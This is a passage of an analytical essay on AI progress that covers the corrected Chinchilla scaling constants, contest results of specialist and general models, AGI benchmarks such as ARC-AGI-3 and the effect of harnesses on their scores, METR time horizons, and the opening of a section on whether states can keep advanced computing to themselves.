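The constants they published turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's graphs, and fitted the formula again:

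| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit of 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

They found two faults. The paper had rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because the original researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also made the results look far more precise than they were. Justifying error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

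With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to

L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

The original constants give 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423, or 1.9209. The totals are close, but with the original constants, much more of the error comes from a shortage of data. Taken literally, they imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The main advice therefore still held after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed it after altering the original analysis in various ways.

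The three rows below use the same formula, with the refitted constants, to show how much it helps to balance model size and training data. Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The last row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND | Size term | Data term | Loss |
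|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Hypothetical | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable error, and another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what was left. Each increase removes less error than the last, but the formula has no point at which more compute stops helping. The formula is only a fit to past measurements, so it may not hold far outside them.

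### How training has changed since

This recipe is now out of date, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the fitting method as widely used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of customers also has to pay for every answer, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train a small model for far longer than the formula recommends. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

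The larger change is that reinforcement learning and long reasoning now account for much of the improvement. The 2022 formula covers neither of them.

### Why lower prediction error is not generality

A loss of 1.97 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. For Gopher the figure is 7.4. Despite this small difference, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla and 60.0 per cent for Gopher on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, the average rose from 54.4 per cent for Gopher to 65.1 per cent for Chinchilla. The formula predicted the small fall in loss, but it has no term for test scores. A panel of 73 forecasters did not foresee the gain either. They had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4 per cent in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that score more than a year earlier.

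Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). On BIG-bench it did worse at some tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. One model can therefore be a better predictor overall than another but worse at some kinds of careful reasoning.

An average can hide this. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the training text belongs to a formal proof. If the model's loss on those tokens rose by a whole point, the model would be much worse at proofs, but its overall loss would rise by only 0.0001. The loss also depends on the text chosen, so a model trained only on weather reports could have a very low loss on them and be useless for everything else.

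The scaling law is evidence that more compute reliably improves a model's predictions of whatever data the developer collects. When that data is varied text, better prediction has also brought gains across many subjects. Researchers have to measure separately how wide a range of subjects a model handles well.

### A programming contest between two kinds of system

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the most direct comparison between hand-built specialisation and general training. It compares several OpenAI models, starting with GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to produce o1, a general reasoning model, then adapted it into o1-ioi, a specialist for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school pupils.

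To build the specialist, OpenAI gave o1 extra training on difficult programming problems and surrounded it with a strategy that people had designed:

1. Split each contest problem into the subtasks that earn points separately.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Have the model also write 256 random test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
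4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, beginning with the hardest subtask.

The later model o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning and had no hand-built contest strategy. OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended. Codeforces is a website where programmers compete for ratings.

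| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation clearly worked, since it raised o1's rating by 541 points. The next general model then added another 510 without it.

The Olympiad results follow the same pattern. The specialist entered the 2024 contest live, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants, and scored 213 points out of 600. Gold required about 360. Its strategy for choosing submissions added nearly 60 points, since choosing at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, so the specialist had often written a good enough program that the strategy didn't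 select. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit.

Some of the difference came from o3 checking its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared their outputs on small cases. This routine emerged from training that rewarded correct answers, without anyone designing it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own products. It ran o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems were not in the training data. It still needed a rule for choosing submissions, and picked the 50 out of about 1,000 attempts on which the model had used the most computation. Above all, o3 had used far more training compute than o1, so the result doesn't show which approach is better with the same amount of compute. A specialist built from o3 might well have beaten o3. The study does show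 that a specialist's lead can be short-lived when general models are improving quickly, which is the situation that the prediction assumes will not produce generality.

Designed strategies are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, generating many candidate solutions, then grouping and ranking them. This brought gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, up to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. The specialised part was a layer around a general-purpose model, and the same model can be used without it for other tasks, such as drafting a letter.

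### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best pre-university mathematicians attempt six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that in July 2024 two specialised systems together scored 28 out of 42, the standard of a silver medal. AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took two to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

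The geometry system was very good within its field. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that it solved 84 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54 per cent for its predecessor. Part of the improvement came from using the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, for the component that suggests steps.

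A year later Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini itself. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's entry got the same score. The Gemini version differed somewhat from the model ordinary customers used, because Google had trained it on many solved mathematics problems and given it hints on how to approach Olympiad problems, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Two months later, Lin and Cheng (2025) announced in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a model from the same line, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had also reached gold-medal level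 at the world finals of a university programming contest.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first to dots-note-3.0, a large language model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Huawei claimed the same result for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, that the rules banned human help, and that the contest's organisers marked the answers.

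An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to four leading systems and said that all of them scored 42, the maximum. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which sell general-purpose models, and one from Axiom Math, a start-up that concentrates on mathematics. This was a private test reported on social media, so it deserves less weight than official marking. If the scores are right, the Olympiad can no longer distinguish the specialist system from the general-purpose ones, though a harder test might.

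In two years, the leading approach at this contest moved from purpose-built provers to language models, and the scores went up. But contest problems are short, have definite answers and suit training by reward unusually well. Success at them is therefore weak evidence of how well language models would do at work that takes months or that a computer cannot mark.

### AlphaFold, where the specialist won

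Protein structure prediction is the best example in favour of specialised systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. Its success earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The comparison is less direct than the one in programming, because AlphaFold competed with other specialised methods and not general models, but nobody achieved the same success by training a chatbot.

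The reason is probably the data. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, point out that AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of measured structures that took scientists fifty years to assemble. Very little of that information is written in prose, so a model could read most of the web without learning it. The question AlphaFold answers also always takes the same form, which lets engineers design the whole program around it. AlphaFold's approach has difficulty too when measurements are scarce. This is common for proteins attached to a membrane or to another molecule, because one of the main ways of measuring structure often fails on them.

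Google has had a similar success with AlphaQubit, which works out where errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Its developers trained it on simulated circuits with inserted errors, which they could generate in nearly unlimited numbers, and then tuned it on data from real hardware. It had a lower error rate than the best human-designed methods. AlphaQubit is a transformer, the same kind of network that underlies large language models, but its training data and single task made it a specialist.

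These cases support the prediction's claim that computing power will yield excellent specialised systems, but they don't show that it will yield only those. A general-purpose model can also run AlphaFold as a tool, much as a biologist does, which is close to the arrangement Drexler described. A user who asks the model a question might not notice that a second system was involved.

### What compute alone does not explain

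Chinchilla was already an example of progress through better use of compute rather than more hardware. Under the refitted formula, a model that balanced size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

GPT-5 is a more recent example. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 likely took less than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had not published the figures, so this is an outside estimate, and it covers only the final training run.

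The explanation is that spending on reinforcement learning had begun to improve models more than the same spending on pre-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving later training at $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies from one test to another.

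Increasing compute alone has also produced disappointing results. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their competitors. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

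Compute still matters. GPT-5's total development probably used more of it than GPT-4.5's once experiments are included. Finding a better method takes many trial runs, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, not on final training runs or serving customers. Developers also can't keep improving models through reinforcement learning on a small budget. By one estimate, they were scaling up that part of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget grows to $200 million in eight months, which is as large as the initial pre-training budget. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

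A sceptic can fairly argue that general AI may need a method nobody has found, so faster computers alone would not be enough. But progress could continue even if hardware stops improving, because better methods have recently greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

### Quantum computers

"Advanced computing" might also mean quantum computers, which store information in physical states that can combine many possibilities. They are faster only on problems for which someone has found an algorithm that exploits those combined states. Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy such algorithms.

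The most famous quantum algorithm finds the factors of large numbers, and much encryption depends on that being difficult. By one estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a conventional supercomputer and hours on a sufficiently large quantum computer. Simulating molecules and materials is another promising use, because they obey quantum physics themselves. For searching an unsorted list, the gain is only quadratic, so a search of a million items takes on the order of a thousand steps. A machine built for code-breaking or chemistry would fit the prediction of specialised government systems better than any language model does.

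Today's AI does not depend on quantum computing. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers on conventional chips, and a quantum computer can take in and give out comparatively little data. Researchers have proposed an algorithm to get round that limit. Training a network with n parameters on n examples, with t passes through the data, takes about t × n² steps on ordinary hardware, while the quantum version would need about n + t × log(n). If n is a trillion and t is one, that is 10²⁴ steps against 10¹². But the algorithm requires a quantum memory that can hold the whole dataset. Nobody has built one at scale, and engineers don't yet know how to make one reliable at an acceptable cost. Spiropulu and Neven themselves acknowledge that it is also unknown whether quantum versions of other machine-learning methods will be better in practice.

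They nevertheless predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the mid-2050s, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. A nearer-term use of quantum computers would be to generate training data, for example by simulating molecules that are hard to measure. Both authors have a stake in the matter, since Neven runs Google's quantum AI laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company. They also speculate that consciousness may depend on quantum processes, but this concerns whether a machine is aware, not how many tasks it can do.

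*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) argues that quantum computing offers no special route to general intelligence. According to the paper, physics limits how much information a finite space can hold and how much of it anyone can read out of a quantum state, so quantum computers cannot do what some writers have hoped, which is to solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time. The paper adds that there is no evidence that general intelligence depends on quantum effects, and that speeding up existing AI programs would not by itself make them general.

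The first part of this argument is convincing, but it counts equally against treating quantum computing as a requirement. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve those uncomputable problems either, and they have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. The claim about speed is weaker. If engineers solve the data problem, a large enough increase in cheap calculation could help a quantum machine's owner train better models, as conventional chips have, which would be a faster version of the present approach.

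## Tests of how general current systems are

A model can reach gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest and still miscount the objects in a photograph, so contest results alone can't show how general it is. Some researchers try to measure breadth by scoring a model on a long list of human abilities. Others give a model tasks it has never seen and record how quickly it works them out.

### Ten abilities and one score

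*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems on ten abilities worth ten points each, so a system with a score of 100 would count as AGI. The abilities are adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory sorts human mental abilities into broad groups, based on a century of statistics about which test scores rise and fall together.

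| Ability | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
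| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored between four and seven points for each. This change would not be expected if advanced computing produced only specialised systems, because a specialised system improves at its own task, whereas GPT-5 gained abilities that GPT-4 lacked.

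Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability without which a person would have to relearn their job every day. The tasks test, for example, whether a system can retell a story after a delay or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder.

The score is arbitrary in some ways. Speed counts for as much as mathematics, and the tasks have to be assessed by hand, so two assessors might not agree exactly. But its target is sensible in one respect, because it compares the machine with one educated adult and not with the combined knowledge of all educated adults. A prediction about human-level AI can't be tested without a human-based definition, though LeCun and his co-authors object to such definitions in general.

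### How to average an uneven profile

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that abilities in a mind don't compensate for each other this way, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. One severe failure can therefore hold back everything else.

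He therefore uses a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. A single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other scores are.

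The table below applies these rules to GPT-5's published scores, with each ability given as a percentage. The last column changes one score, raising memory storage from 0 to 30 per cent, a case Fourati also considers.

| Average | p | GPT-5 as published | With memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 57 | 60 |
| In between | 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0 | 49 |

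The same modest improvement raises one average by three points and another by 54. Any single figure for how close AI is to AGI therefore depends on a judgement about how much one missing ability matters.

Fourati's own figures differ slightly from these. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, and he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. The geometric mean depends heavily on which number he uses. His text describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, but his table gives 16. If he had replaced each zero with one per cent instead, the published scores would give about 39.

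His preferred measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on it and GPT-4 scores 7. The measure seems too harsh for judging breadth. Ignoring the floor, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score about 36 per cent, although its arithmetic mean would be 90. Someone with severe amnesia who can still talk, calculate and reason is not a specialist, though they couldn't do most jobs.

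Fourati supports the figure of 24 by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on the same puzzles by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so the match would need rechecking with newer models. The 57 per cent also comes from a 2025 model, and companies have released several generations since.

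### Comparing machines with actual people

Google DeepMind's framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, lists ten faculties and avoids the averaging problem by not producing a total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

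For each faculty, testers would give the system a range of tasks that its developer has not seen, and an independent party would check the results. The testers would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The system's score would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The resulting profile might show, for example, that a system outperforms 95 per cent of them at reasoning but 10 per cent at learning.

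One possible threshold is to beat the median person in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The real share is higher because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, but most people would still fail, as would a machine that fell slightly short in one faculty.

The framework has not yet established anything about a real model, because the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. The DeepMind group says that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce, and that many good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the questions.

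It also raises the problem of what to test. A model with internet access can look up a battle's date, and a history question then measures search rather than memory. The group concedes that counting this ability is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator, but it prefers to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use.

### Games without instructions

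ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that an in-house studio built for the test. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that a player could not rely on what it had read.

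The score depends on the number of moves. For each completed level, it is

(human moves / system's moves)²,

where the human figure comes from roughly the middle of the group of people who finished that level. A system that takes twice as many moves gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that completes only the first three, using twice the human number of moves, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent.

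Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical person would not solve them all, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

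The best model scored 0.37 per cent at the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then revised the scoring, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. The scores for the next few models come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post by Alberto, and the last score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores are for the foundation's standard test set-up.

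| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

In a different set-up, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games.

### What a harness does

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the current state of the game, keeps a record of what has happened and passes the model's moves to the game. The model's only record of earlier moves is what the harness sends back to it.

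The standard harness lets a model keep any notes it writes between moves, but discards the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public demonstration games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

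The Provider Adapter harness, which gave Astra its 99.9 per cent, does the same two things. With it, memory mattered more than deliberation. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still large.

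Which figure is fairer depends on what the harness contributes. The foundation originally ruled out special harnesses because people can build their own understanding of the games into them. In its early trials, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The higher score reflected the researchers' ingenuity as much as the model's. Keeping a model's reasoning, by contrast, gives it no information about the game. François Chollet, who designed the test, made the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting general settings that any customer can use but not settings made for the test.

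This seems right because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that no human tester had. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. In the standard harness, Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When testers also let it write and run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a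 program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. A general-purpose model was making its own specialised tools as it needed them, much as Drexler expected services to build other services.

The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. People were still far cheaper on this test, as ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The prediction that governments will keep advanced systems rests partly on cost.

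### Did the models train for the test?

A rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months might partly reflect training on similar puzzles. Companies can generate millions of puzzles in a test's style and train a model on them, which would improve its score without making it better at anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that this happened with the earlier versions of the test. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

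The Decoder raised the same doubt about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than the older model on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with the model having been trained on games of this kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

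The foundation tried to limit the problem by making its private games harder than the public ones and different from them. Some of the gain may still come from practice at grid games in general, but that practice teaches a model to explore, guess at rules and revise its guesses. The private games were new to the model, and a program limited to tasks its makers had prepared it for would not have scored 99.9 per cent on them.

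### Longer work and reliable work

Most of these games take a person a few minutes, whereas much valuable work takes days. To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this "50 per cent time horizon" at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

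A 16-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of success on tasks of that length, in a field where models are especially strong. It doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in the *International AI Safety Report*. They wrote in February that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Opus 4.5's horizon of over five hours dates from about the same time, and much of the gap probably comes from requiring success nearly always rather than half the time.

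The newest results also show weak reliability. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports. It leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, with 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for Astra. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it comes first in only four of the nine, and trails other models at programming and office work. It also has the best score on a test of factual recall that takes account of invented answers, but that is only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The same week, OpenAI reported that its mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra had cut the error rate on an internal benchmark from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent, which is a great improvement but still more errors than most employers would accept in work such as bookkeeping.

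Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of the systems they reviewed as "jagged". The systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from small mistakes in a long piece of work. A jagged system can attempt tasks in many fields with uneven results, whereas a narrow system such as a chess program can't attempt legal questions at all.

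### Bodies, lasting memory and awareness

These tests leave out much of what people do at work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure cognitive ability, not physical ability. DeepMind's list includes control of a body but not, so far, touch or smell. Under a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks, a system could qualify without being able to change a tyre. Anyone who expects general AI to do all human work would need separate evidence from robotics.

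Learning on the job is a more serious gap because it is plainly cognitive. Astra learned each game's rules as it played, but it kept what it learned in notes and the session record. Most current systems change their parameters only when their developer trains them, and the DeepMind group thinks a truly adaptable system should retain new skills over time. A harness can store notes for years, which helps with facts and preferences. It is unclear whether notes can replace the gradual improvement a person makes over five years in a job, and ARC-AGI-3 can't test this because its games are too short.

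None of the tests measures awareness. A program could score well on metacognition, which may sound close to awareness, just by judging accurately when it is likely to be wrong.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In a *Nature* comment in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). By reasonable standards, they wrote, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think the conclusion is straightforward once people clear up some confusions, compare machines with humans fairly and stop favouring human ways of thinking. Johnson, writing for their university, connects the argument with Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine succeeds if it can pass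 as human in a written conversation.

The argument that it is unfair to hold AI to a higher standard than people has merit. Someone who can't remember names or read a map still counts as generally intelligent, and most people would do badly at half the subjects a chatbot can discuss.

The field moves quickly, though, and the comment came out before any model had scored even 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. People were solving the test's games without having seen them before, while the best models could hardly begin. This was a good reason to doubt that the models of early 2026 had human-level flexibility, but Astra has since removed that particular reason.

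Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in *Nature* with two colleagues. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he says such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, with real-world flexibility, which he considers the core of general intelligence. The longer version of the reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, extends the criticism to fluent writing and even to correct solutions of open mathematical problems.

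Marcus is right that a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how a system copes with a messy situation, and the error rates above support him. The claim in his title is weaker. A system that used a statistical method to reach human-level performance across most cognitive tasks would meet the common definition of AGI, whatever one thought of the method. People design language models and know their basic operating principle, whereas nobody designed the human mind. This difference is a reason for caution in comparing the two, but it doesn't limit what the models can do.

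ARC Prize has taken a position between the two camps. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call the model AGI. It had already said, when it launched the test, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the world often does not, so the test is better at showing that a system lacks general intelligence than at showing that it has it. OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, does not settle the question either. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

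The disagreement is about whether current systems are general enough, so it gives little support to the prediction that AI systems will only ever be specialised. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 at least some points in nine out of ten abilities. Those who claim that general AI will never come now need to explain why the remaining weaknesses, above all long-term memory and reliability, should not improve as reasoning, vision and hearing did.

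## Historical cases: can states keep advanced computing to themselves?

Governments could end up holding the most capable AI whether or not it becomes general. Since the 1940s, they have several times built advanced computing technology in secret or tried to keep it from others, and those attempts are the best evidence of how long such control lasts.

### The argument for state possession

The argument that states will keep advanced AI for themselves needs five premises:

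1. The technology gives its holder a decisive military or scientific advantage.
2. The state can build it, or seize it from whoever does.
3. The state can keep it secret.
4. Rival states and private firms cannot reproduce it soon.
5. The state gains more from withholding it than from letting a civilian market develop.

Premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. A state may keep its own discovery secret for decades and still lose its advantage because someone else makes the same discovery independently.

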